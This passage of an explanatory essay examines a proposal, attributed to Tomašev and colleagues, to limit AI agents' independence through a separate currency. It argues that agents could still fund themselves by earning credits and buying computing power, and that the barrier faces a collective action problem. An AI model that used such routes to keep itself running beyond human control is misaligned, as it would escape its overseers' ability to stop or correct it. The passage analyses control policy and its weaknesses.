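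The barrier would not prevent self-funding if hosts accepted the credits. Tomašev and colleagues expect that agents could use their currency to bid for computing power, among other things. An agent could then keep running by earning credits and spending them on computing power, without needing dollars. Chile's copper money could buy only weapons and their upkeep, so officers still depended on the ordinary budget for pay. An AI system has no soldiers to pay, and a currency that buys only computing power would cover most of its needs. Using a separate economy to limit AI systems' independence would therefore require controlling the sale of computing power as well as currency exchange.

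No company or government can create the barrier alone, either, which Tomašev and colleagues call a collective action problem. A company that kept its agents in a separate market could lose customers to a rival whose agents traded freely for dollars, so each company has a reason to let others keep their agents separate instead. Governments could require all companies to use the barrier, but agents might move to countries without that requirement.
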